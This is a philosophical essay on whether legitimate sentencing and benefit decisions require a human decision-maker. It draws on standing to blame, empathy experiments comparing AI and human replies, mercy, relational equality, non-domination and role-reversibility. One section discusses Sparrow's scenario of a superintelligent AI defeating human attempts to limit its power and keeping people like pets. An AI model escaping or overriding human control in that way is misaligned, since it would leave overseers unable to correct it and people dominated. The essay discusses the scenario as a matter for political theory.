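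Suppose a city illegally kept the burglar out of decent schools and housing, and he then stole to pay his rent. He could say "You're involved in it yourself" to the city's judge as well as to its machine. A human decision-maker is therefore not enough for standing. The judge may have opposed the city's policies, as Jonas opposed the Nazis, and so be entitled to blame the burglar herself, but she sentences him on behalf of a community that is not entitled to blame him.

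Taylor thinks such a state should keep public agents in control of sentencing, because the contradiction is then easier to see than if the state hid behind an opaque program or a private company. That is a good reason for openness, but it concedes that the judge cannot condemn legitimately. Handing sentencing to a machine would not solve the problem either, because the state would still be complicit even if the machine is not a hypocrite.

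If Shelby is right, the argument from standing gives no reason to prefer a human judge to a machine in such a state. People elsewhere would also have reason to look at how their own state treats poor defendants before objecting to a machine on grounds of standing.

### Whether a jury or a statute could condemn

A court could let a jury convict a burglar and a machine set the length of his sentence. Shelby holds that the conviction, not the sentence, expresses condemnation. If so, a machine could choose the sentence and the conviction would still express the condemnation that Feinberg valued.

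Taylor thinks the sentence also matters, citing Robert Nozick's idea that punishment shows a criminal how wrong his act was. A jury that convicts a petty thief and a racist murderer condemns both, but victims would object if the two men got the same term. Parliament could write most of this difference into a statute, with three years for burgling an occupied house at night and six months for burgling an empty shed, and a machine could apply the scale. But Parliament cannot foresee every detail, and somebody has to decide how much it matters that a particular burglar stole a dead child's photographs.

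Risk scores fit badly with the view that punishment should express condemnation of the crime. If a machine adds a year to a burglar's sentence because men with his record often reoffend, the extra year does not reflect how wrong the burglary was. The same is true if a human judge adds the year for that reason. Someone who holds this view should therefore object to sentencing by predicted risk, whether a machine or a judge makes the prediction.

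Chakravarti (2026), a political scientist who studies juries, argues that the verdict must stay with people. She begins with the film *Mercy*, released in January 2026, in which an AI judge gives a police officer 90 minutes to prove that he did not murder his wife. To survive, he has to lower his "guilt score" from 97.5% to 92%. She argues that such a score measures only the quantity of uncertainty, while jurors also have to consider its quality, such as whether a doubt means they should talk for longer or that the evidence is too weak.

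That contrast alone does not rule out machines, because statisticians already distinguish uncertainty that more evidence would reduce from uncertainty that would remain, and a program could report both. Chakravarti's more important claim is that jurors bear a burden. They know they may inflict pain on an innocent person, they imagine themselves in the defendant's place, and by convicting him they accept responsibility for his punishment. This fits Duff's picture of fellow citizens who call someone to answer. It also identifies a loss that would remain even if a machine's verdicts were perfect, because nobody would have had to face what they were doing to the defendant.

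The history she cites supports this only in part. The legal scholar James Whitman traces the reasonable doubt rule to medieval Christians, who feared for their own souls if they judged and punished others. He suggests that requiring unanimity gives jurors "moral comfort" because twelve people share the responsibility. The old rules therefore helped jurors live with the burden as well as making them feel it. England now accepts some verdicts by ten jurors to two, and many defendants plead guilty and never face a jury.

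Jurors' anguish may protect a defendant by making them slower to convict on thin evidence, but a machine could provide the same protection with a higher threshold for conviction. The most plausible form of the argument is that a community should not condemn one of its members unless some of its people are willing to do it themselves. This supports having humans decide the verdict more clearly than it supports having them calculate the length of the sentence.

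### Where the argument applies

Feinberg's parking fine also shows that the argument applies only to decisions that condemn someone. When the welfare office refuses the woman's claim for disability benefit, it tells her that she does not meet a condition, but it does not accuse her of anything. The refusal may do her great harm, but nobody needs standing to blame to make it. The same is true of refusing a taxi licence to someone who fails an eyesight test, and of most civil claims over debts and contracts. An agency may still need democratic authorisation to act in the public's name in such cases.

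Even within criminal justice, the argument does not cover some decisions. A court that jails a man before trial because he might flee is not supposed to condemn him, since the law still presumes him innocent. Taylor extends his principle to parole hearings, but a parole board that asks only whether a prisoner is now safe to release does not need to condemn him again.

Whether standing matters depends on what the official is telling the person, not on which office the official works in. If the welfare office found that the woman had exaggerated her illness to get money, it would be calling her a cheat. Its standing to say that would matter, even if it described the result as an overpayment and only sent her a bill.

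## Empathy, mercy and attention to the individual case

Lord Sumption's complaint that AI lacks empathy concerns the failure to understand the person being judged. A judge may have every right to condemn a burglar without understanding him, and the same failure can harm someone who claims a benefit as much as someone who faces prison. The complaint is hard to assess because people use "empathy" to mean several different things.

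### Three kinds of empathy

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, distinguish between sharing a person's feelings, working out what the person thinks or feels, and caring enough to want to reduce their suffering. An officer reading a woman's claim for disability benefit might feel a little of her exhaustion. He might work out that when she writes that she "manages" the housework, she means that it takes her three days. Or he might want things to go better for her. People can have any one of these without the others. A con artist can know what his victim is thinking without caring about her, and a nurse can care about a patient's pain without feeling any of it.

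Wenger and colleagues hold that AI has no emotional experience, so it can neither share feelings nor really want to relieve suffering. By their reasoning, AI might still work out someone's perspective, so whether the decision-maker must be human depends largely on why empathy is needed. Officials may need it to understand the facts of a person's life, or to show mercy when a rule is too harsh. A different argument is that the person affected should have the experience of being heard by another person, whatever the decision.

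Understanding the facts seems to require only the ability to work out her perspective. An officer who has been ill himself may find that easier, because he remembers what exhaustion is like. But a healthy officer of 25 has no such memory and has to rely on what patients and doctors say about it, and a language model has read far more of that than he has.

### Whether a rule fits the person

A rule that refuses benefit to anyone who can walk more than 50 metres is a generalisation. Most people who can walk that far may need little help, but a few need a great deal. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, uses "individual justice" to mean that officials should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this aim. A system trained on past claims treats a claimant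 as one of a group of people with similar records. More data makes the group smaller but doesn't show whether the claimant is an exception within it. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly argues that predictive algorithms draw their authority from facts about populations, and that this is incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice.

Taken literally, individual justice is impossible for humans too. An officer who concludes from four rests in 200 metres that someone is seriously ill is generalising from what he knows about other people's bodies. However, a human can take account of something nobody thought to list in advance, which is a more defensible version of Binns's claim.

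Sentencing is the best place to test this argument. Daly explains in *Artificial Administration in Action* that a judge has to analyse the particular offender and offence as well as the public interest. Suppose a program sentences burglars from a fixed list of facts. It starts at 24 months for burgling a house at night, adds 9 if someone was at home, 6 for previous convictions and 3 if the burglar stayed a long time, then takes off 6 for a guilty plea. A man to whom all of these apply gets 36 months. But he stayed for 40 minutes because he had found the householder, a woman of 80, on the bathroom floor with a broken hip. He called an ambulance and sat with her until it came, which is how the police caught him. The program has a field for time spent in the house but none for the reason, so it added three months to his sentence because he stayed to help her.

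A judge who heard the ambulance crew's evidence would drop those three months and might take off another 12, leaving a sentence of 21 months. The programmers could add a field for helping the victim, but the next burglar will have different circumstances, so their list of fields will never be complete.

A language model isn't limited to a fixed list of factors and could read the ambulance crew's statement, but it would still have to recognize why the statement mattered. In Posner and Saran's experiment, a defendant's being sympathetic did not affect GPT-4o's decisions, but that result tells us little about newer models. Researchers could find out whether newer models recognize such facts in burglary cases by giving them pairs of files that differ only in an unusual mitigating fact. Binns may be right about today's systems, but the claim that only humans can notice such facts is empirical,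 and better models could refute it.

Someone also has to put the fact in the file. If the burglar is ashamed or badly represented, the fact may come out only if the judge asks why he stayed so long.

### Equity and mercy

Aristotle thought that any law will sometimes go wrong because it has to be general. He held that a judge should then correct it by deciding as the lawmaker would have if he had known about the case. He called this *epieikeia*, usually translated as "equity". Shiner notes in *Aristotle's Theory of Equity* that Aristotle uses the word often in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, the *Rhetoric* and the *Politics*.

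The ancient Greeks used one word, *epieikeia*, for both attention to the particulars of a case and leniency. The link is puzzling, since a judge who looks closely at a case might just as easily find that the crime was worse than it seemed. Nussbaum (1993), in *Equity and Mercy*, explains it by arguing that life puts many obstacles in the way of acting well, so someone who studies how a person came to do wrong will usually find more reasons to soften the punishment than to increase it. She contrasts this attitude with an older Greek idea of justice as restoring a balance, in which the punishment must match the wrong and the wrongdoer's history hardly matters.

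Nussbaum then goes further, drawing on the Roman philosopher Seneca to argue that a merciful judge may find a man fully to blame and still give him a lighter sentence. The judge follows his life much as a reader follows a character in a novel, while remembering her own faults.

Equity and mercy therefore raise different problems for a machine. The burglar's kindness to the householder made his conduct less bad, so 21 months is a more accurate sentence than 36. A machine that understood the evidence could reach the same figure. Suppose instead that he deserves the full 21 months, but the story of his childhood moves the judge to give him 15. Making a machine more accurate would not lead it to do this, because 15 months is less than he deserves. Programmers could tell it to deduct six months from the sentence of anyone with a certain kind of childhood, but that would only be a milder rule.

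Mercy is also hard to defend in humans. If the burglar's childhood means that he deserves only 15 months, that sentence is just and requires no mercy. If he deserves 21, the judge has been too lenient, and another burglar who got 21 from a sterner judge may feel cheated. The philosopher Ransome suggests that mercy and justice may be irreconcilable in criminal law. One possible reply is that a judge can punish someone less than he deserves without wronging anybody, just as a lender can forgive part of a debt. But the lender is giving up his own money, while the judge acts for the public and the victim.

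Huq's view that people may hope for mercy but have no right to it seems correct. If so, a sentence is not illegitimate just because the judge showed no mercy, which limits how far Nussbaum's argument can support the claim that legitimate authority requires a human. A system that could never show mercy might still be worse to live under. Nussbaum's emphasis on the judge's own faults suggests why mercy might require a human, and it resembles the equality argument that a judge should be someone who could one day be judged.

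### Whom empathy favours

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that sharing people's feelings is a bad guide to helping them. We feel more for people who are near, attractive or similar to us, and more for one person we can picture than for a thousand we can't. In an experiment by C. Daniel Batson and colleagues (1995), which Bloom discusses, participants heard about Sheri, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment. They could move her ahead of other children who needed the treatment more. About three-quarters of those told to imagine how she felt moved her ahead, compared with about a third of those told to stay objective.

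Bloom recommends compassion guided by reason, so he objects mainly to sharing other people's feelings. But Batson's participants only tried to imagine Sheri's perspective, and that was enough to make them unfair to children they had heard nothing about. A judge who reads one burglar's life like a novel may likewise be unfair to burglars whose lawyers tell their stories badly.

Outcomes vary with the judge. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, examines American asylum decisions. Colombians who applied in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Coglianese cites similar figures for disability claims. Among the 15 most active judges in one office of the US Social Security Administration, some granted fewer than 10% of claims and others more than 90%.

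These figures do not show that empathy caused the differences, since judges also disagree about the law and about whom to believe. But two judges who hear similar mixes of cases and attend closely to each person should not differ this much. For many applicants, which judge they draw must matter more than anything particular about their lives.

The most famous evidence is much weaker. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) studied 1,112 rulings by Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. The judges ruled in favor of about 65% of prisoners at the start of a session and almost none at the end. After a food break, the rate returned to about 65%. Many people concluded that hungry judges are harsh.

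Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied the same year that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who succeed less often, usually came last. Danziger and his co-authors answered that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account. In 2016, Andreas Glöckner made a different criticism, using simulations. Favourable rulings take longer, so if judges avoid starting a long case just before a break, the last cases in a session will mostly be refusals even if hunger has no effect. Tiredness or hunger may have had some effect, but probably a much smaller one than the study reported.

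Giving everyone a human judge would not remove this variation, which counts as noise unless real differences between cases explain it. Binns warns that giving a human judge only to some people can itself be unjust. If a program decides most claims and officers review only those that catch their attention, people who write moving letters may get individual justice while the program applies the general rule to everyone else.

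### What experiments on AI empathy have found

Experiments suggest that a machine can respond at least as kindly as a person, although many people assume it would be worse. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants. They read short accounts of good and bad experiences and compared replies from GPT-4 with replies from people. In the third experiment, the people were trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. Participants rated the AI replies 4.08 on average for compassion on a five-point scale, and the volunteers' replies 3.47. The gap was 0.83 when participants did not know who had written each reply and 0.38 when they did.

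Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, isolated the effect of believing that a human wrote a reply. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, people described their own emotional situations and received replies that AI had written. Participants who were told that a human had written the replies found them more empathic and supportive than other participants did, and felt better after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care. Even people who believed they had a human's reply valued it less if they suspected that AI had helped.

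The two sets of results are compatible, because people can prefer the words that AI produces and still want a person to have written them. In three of four studies by Wenger and colleagues, participants imagined themselves in situations such as a father's sudden death, then chose a reply from a deck marked "human" or one marked "AI", knowing that the labels were true. They picked the human deck between 57% and 62% of the time, yet rated the AI replies higher. The AI's lead was about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduate assistants had written the human replies. It shrank to about 0.2 when the researchers used better human replies, including some from crisis responders. Some of the AI's apparent advantage may therefore come from comparing it with unskilled human writers.

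Labelling advice as AI-generated does not always matter so much. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to rate the empathy in relationship advice, scoring understanding, care and shared feeling separately. People rated the AI's advice higher than human advice for understanding and care, but not for shared feeling. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label made no significant difference to any rating. In the second, with 500 participants and more prominent labels, calling the advice AI-generated lowered ratings of overall quality and reduced ratings of shared feeling from 3.41 to 3.08 out of five. The researchers had chosen texts that readers found especially human, which may have weakened the label's effect.

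### What the ratings say about judging

People in these experiments rated comforting words, but none of them had lost a case, and in Ovsyannikova's experiments the replies were addressed to other people. Medical research has a similar weakness. In the comparisons covered by the review *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026), the raters included medical students and people standing in for patients, and most studies measured empathy with a single question. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* sensibly points out that such results do not establish better care over time or moral competence.

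Courts differ from these experiments in a more basic way, because a sympathetic reply usually takes the writer's side, while a judge has to hear both sides and may have to disbelieve one of them. If a judge in a custody case told the mother that her anger was completely justified before hearing from the father, the mother might rate the judge five out of five for compassion, but an appeal court would probably order a new hearing.

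The AI's kind replies are also very alike. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) classified the contents of thousands of replies to people who had asked for support online. Between 83% and 90% of the AI replies fitted one template, in which the model restated the person's problem, assured them that their feelings were normal, and then gave advice or information. Human replies were more varied. In the first of the paper's two studies, the three models shared no personal experiences and rarely asked questions. One model asked questions in 0.9% of its replies, and the model that asked most often did so in 10.9%.

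That last result matters more for judging than any rating of compassion, because the burglar's story comes out only if somebody asks about the 40 minutes. The models were writing a single message, with no indication that anyone would answer, so they might ask more questions in a real hearing, and a court could instruct them to. Still, a reader can feel perfectly understood by a reply that would have suited almost anybody, so a warm refusal letter is no evidence that the office considered her circumstances.

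### Being heard

Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, draws on decades of research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others into why people accept decisions that go against them. People want to put their own case, even when doing so is unlikely to change the result. They also want to believe that the official is trying to be fair, to be treated politely as full members of society, and to see the same rules applied to everyone. Peluso Lopes argues that deciding cases with AI can damage these perceptions in ways that human judging does not.

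This is evidence about perceived legitimacy, but one of the beliefs is about the decision-maker's motive. If Wenger and colleagues are right that AI cannot really care about anyone, a claimant who thinks the machine is trying to be fair to her is mistaken, and nobody has listened to her, however satisfied or heard she feels.

It is hard to say how much she has lost. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* replies to the psychologist Anat Perry, who doubts that AI can convey real empathy. It argues that the value of empathy does not depend only on what the recipient thinks of it, since a parent's empathy is valuable whether or not the child believes it is genuine. That example can also support Perry's side, because the parent's empathy is valuable partly because the parent really notices what is wrong and does something about it. A machine that changes its decision because of what the woman tells it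 provides at least the practical benefit of empathy, which an official who nods kindly after making up his mind does not.

A machine can't give a claimant another person who knows what happened to her. Many people reasonably want that. But if legitimacy required it, much of what human officials already do would be illegitimate, because an officer who decides a claim from the file has never met the claimant and will soon forget her.

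### Human contact without a human decision

Coglianese, who named the better decision argument, agrees that a fully automated state would be short of human feeling, though he thinks it could be more accurate, more accountable and even fairer than the present one. He proposes letting machines decide and having officials spend the time they save talking to people. According to one study he cites, US federal employees spend only 2% of their time communicating with people outside their agencies, which is less than an hour a week.

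Coglianese also thinks the law would have to change. To decide what procedure someone is due, American courts weigh the private interest at stake, the chance of reducing errors and the burden on the government. Automation does well on that test because listening isn't one of the factors. Coglianese suggests that courts consider a right to human empathy instead of a right to a human decision. Under such a right, when the stakes are high enough, an agency that automates its decisions would have to provide people who listen and help.

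The proposal's practical weakness is that governments often automate to save money, and a finance ministry may prefer to keep the savings. In Indiana's welfare pilot, claimants lost the caseworkers they used to phone. A legal right might prevent this, but only if courts were willing to tell governments how many people to employ.

The harder question is what the listener is allowed to do. If the listener can only express sympathy, the woman may reasonably feel that the office has hired someone to keep her calm. If the listener can correct the file, she can record that the woman needed four rests to cover the 200 metres and a day in bed afterwards, and the machine will decide on better information. Mercy also requires that someone be able to depart from the rule when the facts are right but the result is still too harsh. A listener with that power would decide the cases where she used it, and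 she would have to consider the others to know where it was needed.

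## Relational equality and non-domination

A caseworker who bends a harsh rule to pay a woman her disability benefit is being kind, but she knows he could have refused, and she may have spent the whole interview trying to make him like her. Two ideals explain what could be wrong with this even though she gets her money. Relational equality is the ideal that people relate as equals, with none ranked above another. Non-domination means not being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, even if no one uses it. Philosophers developed both ideals with human superiors in mind, and it isn't obvious that either counts against a machine.

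### Why a ruler who decides well may still wrong people

In her 1999 article *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Elizabeth Anderson criticised philosophers who thought equality meant compensating people for bad luck. She imagined a State Equality Board that sends disabled people a cheque, with a letter explaining that their defects make their lives less worth living than other people's. Even if the amount is right, the board has told them that they are inferior. Anderson thought egalitarians should instead try to end oppression and build a community whose members stand as equals.

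In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that people have a claim against being anyone else's inferior, and that this explains much of political thought, including why we value democracy and object to corruption. The hierarchies he means are differences in power, authority or regard between natural persons, which are individual human beings rather than companies or states. Slavery and caste are the worst examples, but a wise lord who settles his tenants' quarrels fairly is also their superior.

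Some inequalities of power are harmless. Icardi, in *Relations of Inferiority*, gives the example of a student, who stands below her teacher but does not necessarily have a complaint. Kolodny objects only to hierarchies that nothing tempers, and a hierarchy is tempered when the power is only occasional. An exam invigilator, for example, can order people to be silent for three hours without being their master.

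*Democracy and Social Equality* goes further, arguing that inequalities of political power are at best contingently related to social inequality. A clerk who can refuse a duke a passport is hardly the duke's social superior. Kolodny could reply that strict rules limit the clerk's power. But if the essay is right, the caseworker's power may not make the woman his inferior, in which case replacing him with a machine would not make her more equal.

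The ideal of non-domination is Philip Pettit's. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes his definition, on which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to consider the interests and opinions of the people affected. A benevolent dictator therefore dominates his subjects even if he interferes only to help them. A government can tax people without dominating them if they can effectively contest what it does. Pettit also suggests an "eyeball test" of whether people can look each other in the eye without needing to bow and scrape.

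In Kolodny's account of relational equality, the superior is a human being, while in Pettit's account of non-domination it must be an agent, which can be a person, a company or another group, but not a mere system or network. Software that decides benefit claims is not a human being and may not be an agent.

### How a machine might make people more equal

*Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) argues that governments can promote freedom and equality by using automated systems to avoid the need for human discretion. Sparks and Jayaram think this would realise the rule of law more completely. If the trouble with power is human domination and hierarchy, taking decisions away from human officials should reduce both.

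Suppose Parliament sets the conditions for disability benefit and a program applies them to everyone, including caseworkers and the minister's mother. Claimants no longer have anybody to charm or fear. They can swear at the program without affecting their claims, and no official can pay a friend or punish someone who complained last year. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, many legal scholars have come to see automation and standardisation as an ideal.

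Jean-Jacques Rousseau supports this argument in *Emile* (1762), where he wrote that depending on things does not harm our freedom, whereas depending on people does. If snow blocks the only road out of a village, the villagers are stuck, but nobody has become their superior. If a landowner blocks the road and opens it only for those he likes, the villagers will soon learn to flatter him. If the program is like the snow, a right to a human decision would be a right to have a superior, because the program's refusal does not subject the woman to anyone, even if it is a misfortune or the result of a bad law.

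This is a good argument about rules that require no judgement, such as an age limit. But somebody has to judge whether an illness is severe enough. The caseworker's discretion passes to the people who write the program if they decide this in advance, or to the program if they leave the decision to it.

Sparks and Jayaram acknowledge that relational theories can also be read as requiring more than the absence of superiors. Anderson's ideal, for example, is partly that people live together as equals. A hermit has no superiors, but he does not live among equals, and citizens of a state who never had to face one another might be in a similar position. This may be a loss, but a rushed interview with a caseworker seems unlikely to make up for it.

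### The people behind the machine

Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, studies "algorithmic intermediaries", computer systems that carry and actively shape communication and interaction between people. They include search engines, social media and the software that monitors warehouse workers. These systems normally give power to the people who design or run them. Lazar thinks a person's relationship with a bot can, so far, be reduced to relationships with the people who steer the company or deploy the bot. On this view, the woman whose claim the program refuses does have superiors, at the ministry and at the firm that sold it the software.

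Lazar's definition of an intermediary excludes software that only analyses information for an official, such as a program that calculates a risk score for a judge to consult about bail. But a chatbot that interviewed the woman, chose which questions to ask and sent the office a summary would seem to fit the definition. If the chatbot never asked how she felt the day after walking 200 metres, she might never get to mention that.

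A caseworker can cut her off too, so Lazar needs to explain what is new about algorithmic intermediaries. He says that laws and languages shape millions of lives, but nobody can change them at will. A human go-between, such as Iago in *Othello*, can adapt his methods to each victim but cannot manage many at once. Algorithmic intermediaries can reach as many people as a law does and adapt to each of them, and their owners can change them without anyone else's cooperation. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, decided to alter Facebook's News Feed to reduce the spread of politically polarising posts.

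A minister who wanted to approve fewer claims would once have needed hundreds of caseworkers to become stricter. Some would have objected, a few might have told a newspaper, and many would have carried on as before. When software decides the claims, one person can change the threshold overnight, and the letters to claimants will be as polite as before. A claimant is no longer subject to a low-ranking official whose name she knows, but people she has never heard of now have more power over her.

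Lazar also describes an imaginary online city, Pre-Emptopolis, where software makes forbidden actions impossible. Nobody can steal or assault anyone, so the city needs no police and nobody has to decide whether to obey. We would still want to know what gives the designers the right to decide what is possible. This is a good answer to the comparison with snow, because nobody decides where snow falls.

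So automation does not abolish hierarchy, and it can make the remaining hierarchy steeper and harder to see. Claimants are not necessarily worse off, because a woman whose caseworker used to bully her may reasonably prefer a distant minister. The remaining hierarchy also doesn't show that a human should decide her claim, since a minister with obedient caseworkers could do everything that a minister with software can. It matters more who can change the threshold and who can stop them, which depends partly on elections and on ministers' responsibility to parliament.

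### Whether a machine can be a master

Lazar holds that an AI system itself exercises power when it makes decisions that materially affect people and that its designers and users could not foresee and control. His example is Claude, which Anthropic trained on a list of principles drawn from sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The principles overlapped and conflicted, and none ranked above the others, so the model did much of the interpreting. Lazar adds that a system can exercise power without being morally responsible for it.

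A ministry might tell a language model to be fair to claimants and careful with public money. In a close case, the model would decide which mattered more, and a claimant might lose because of a judgement that no human had made. Kolodny's theory seems to imply that the claimant would have no complaint of inferiority, at least against the model. Under Pettit's theory, the answer depends on whether the model is an agent.

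Sparrow argues that an AI could be a master, but he is writing about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. In 1970, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said of such machines, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Many people who worry about this prospect hope to make the AI friendly, but Sparrow thinks that would leave the main problem unsolved. A superintelligent AI could defeat our attempts to limit its power, so a friendly one would spare us only because it wanted to, and we would still be in the position of pets with a kind owner.

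Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", which means that the powerful must justify what they do and that people can stop them if the justification fails. He therefore denies that a friendly AI could leave people free simply by asking what they wanted and doing it, as civil servants are supposed to do for a government. Citizens can, in the last resort, overthrow a government, but not a superintelligence. Even if the AI were certain never to want to harm people, they would not be free, because it still could if it wanted to. They would be free only if the AI *could not* act against them, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. Sparrow is unsure whether something with such fixed desires would count as an agent, and he doubts that anyone could impose them on a superintelligence.

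This standard is very demanding. The army of a peaceful democracy could probably seize power if enough soldiers wanted to, but most people would not call its citizens slaves. Lazar sets Pettit's ideal aside partly for this reason. He thinks eliminating every possibility of domination is neither possible nor desirable, and he would rather reduce the risk of wrongful interference. Sparrow could answer that soldiers depend on other people, who can refuse to cooperate, whereas a superintelligence might depend on nobody. That difference is real, but it concerns how likely resistance is to succeed, and Lazar already wants to measure likelihood.

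*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2025) replies to Sparrow that being dominated by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad. Many religious believers think they live under a power that could do anything to them, and few seem to regard this as slavery. But they usually believe that God is perfectly good and made them, and nobody has comparable grounds for trusting a machine. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, and insists only that they would be giving up their freedom.

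If a future in which humans live like well-kept pets seems degrading, Kolodny's theory has trouble explaining why, because that future would contain no human superior. His defenders could extend the theory to non-human superiors, or they could say that the degradation is really a loss of control over our common life, which is a different complaint.

Benefits software is not a superintelligence, and the ministry can withdraw it, although the woman cannot. If the ministry accepts every result and hears no appeals, she has no more protection than Minsky's pets. But the ministry has left her in that position and could change it, so it makes more sense to say that the ministry, rather than the software, dominates her.

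Sparrow also predicts that people would pander to a powerful AI, much as dogs try to please their owners. Job applicants already do something similar when they fill their CVs with words they think will get them past screening software. The woman might likewise learn which phrases help a claim. This is tiresome and may make her application less honest, but it seems less humiliating than flattering a caseworker, since the software cannot enjoy it.

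### Judges who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) raise an objection to machine judges that would apply even if the machines judged better than any human. Their objection rests on role-reversibility, the condition that whoever judges could one day be judged under the same rules. A juror who convicts a burglar knows that she or her son could be on trial next year. They think this makes judgment a form of self-rule, and they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. They admit that role-reversibility was not the main historical reason for juries, but they count it among the best reasons to keep them.

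The condition cannot require that the judge be able to face the same charge as the defendant. Under English law, only a mother can commit infanticide, and only against her own baby, but nobody thinks this makes a male judge unfit to try the case. He could be prosecuted for other crimes by the same courts under the same procedures, and that seems to be enough. The condition may then be too easy to meet, because a rich judge is subject to the law against begging even though he will never need to beg.

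A foreign arbitrator may decide a dispute between two English builders under a law that has never governed her own affairs. The builders agreed to this, so consent may take the place of role-reversibility. But consent does not explain every case. Lord Sumption, who thinks AI should never replace human judges, sat as an overseas judge on Hong Kong's highest court until 2024, and defendants there had not chosen him. Hong Kong's law applied to him when he visited, but it governed much less of his life than theirs. If his judgments were legitimate, a judge does not need to share much of the defendant's legal position.

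Children are the hardest case for the condition that judge and judged could exchange roles. England prosecutes children from the age of ten, and the adults who judge them cannot become children again. The condition can still be met if it covers a whole life, since those adults were once children. It might even explain why an adult who remembers being a frightened child makes a better judge of one. But the exchange remains one-sided, because no child can judge an adult. Similarly, a foreign resident who cannot register to vote can stand trial in England but cannot sit on the jury.

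These cases leave a looser requirement that judges have something to lose under a legal system much like the one they apply. Judges who could suffer from a bad procedure have a motive to keep it fair, and they may find it easier to imagine how it feels to be subject to it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, argues that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends of this sort, and that AI judges might achieve the same ends by other means. Similarly, an airline doesn't need an autopilot to fear dying if it can test whether the autopilot lands safely.

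This reply is weaker against the idea that nobody should be above the law. A king whom no court can try has a privilege that his subjects lack, even if he never commits a crime. But a machine gains nothing from being immune to prosecution for theft. It is outside the law in the way a calculator is, which makes it an unusual judge but does not give it the king's privilege. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson therefore need to show that judgment must come from a fellow member of the community, and not just that nobody may escape the rules that apply to everyone else.

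Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) defend this more fully in a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*. They argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. They trace the idea through Anaximander, Aristotle and Seneca. People who know they could have done the same thing are plausibly more willing to forgive it, although some former heavy drinkers judge drunks harshly. But Huq's point that nobody has a right to mercy still applies.

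The later article is also hard to reconcile with the earlier one, because if mercy cannot in principle be automated, robot defendants would not make robot judges acceptable. Perhaps a robot that could really stand trial would have so much at stake that making it a judge would no longer count as automation. In that case, the judge must have a life under the law that can go badly, but need not be human. Whether an AI could have such a life depends on its moral status. A large fine for the software company would not meet this requirement. It might make the company careful, but nobody there would think "that could have been me" when the machine sent a burglar to prison.

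The condition also fits some human officials better than others. A welfare officer on a modest salary could easily become ill and need the benefit she administers, but a senior judge is much less likely ever to stand trial for burglary.

### Dignity as a rank that everyone holds

The judges who told Satterthwaite that only a human should find a defendant guilty appealed to dignity, a word that people often use to express little more than disapproval. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives it a more definite meaning in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012). He points out that dignity used to mean high rank, such as a bishop's or a duke's. He suggests that everyone now holds a high rank, and that societies became more equal by giving everyone the treatment once reserved for nobles rather than by taking it away from nobles.

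Waldron thinks legal hearings show what dignity as a status involves. A person has a point of view and can argue about what the law means for her, so applying a law to her is different from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a derelict house. Relational equality and non-domination mainly restrict what officials may do. A welfare office might place nobody above a claimant and let a watchdog check its power, yet still process her claim without considering what she has to say. Dignity as a status also requires the office to let her speak and to take her argument into account.

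A machine could be part of such a procedure if what the person being judged said could change its decision. Someone who wants a human judge therefore needs another premise, and one can be drawn from the history of rank. Until 1948, the House of Lords tried peers accused of serious crimes. If everyone now has a noble's rank, perhaps everyone may insist on trial by fellow citizens. But a noble who refused to be judged by commoners was partly protecting his superiority over them, and that part of the privilege isn't worth extending to anyone.

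Equal status gives a firmer reason to object when only some people get a human decision-maker. If courts kept judges for company disputes but used software to decide evicted tenants' cases, the tenants could reasonably conclude that the state thought their cases were not worth a person's time. Kolodny would call this a disparity of regard, and the people who designed the courts would be responsible for it. Satterthwaite's concern for litigants with "small" claims supports the same objection. The objection would no longer apply if the software decided company disputes too, but making it more accurate would not be enough as long as everybody still saw a human judge as the better treatment.

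### Safeguards without a human decision-maker

An individual appeal does little to check the people who control the machine. The woman may get her walking distance corrected while the minister's new threshold still excludes thousands of others. To check the minister, people need to know who set the threshold and when it changed, and they need a way to have it reversed. Lazar argues that when people can force the powerful to follow proper procedures, they gain some power in return, which makes the relationship more equal.

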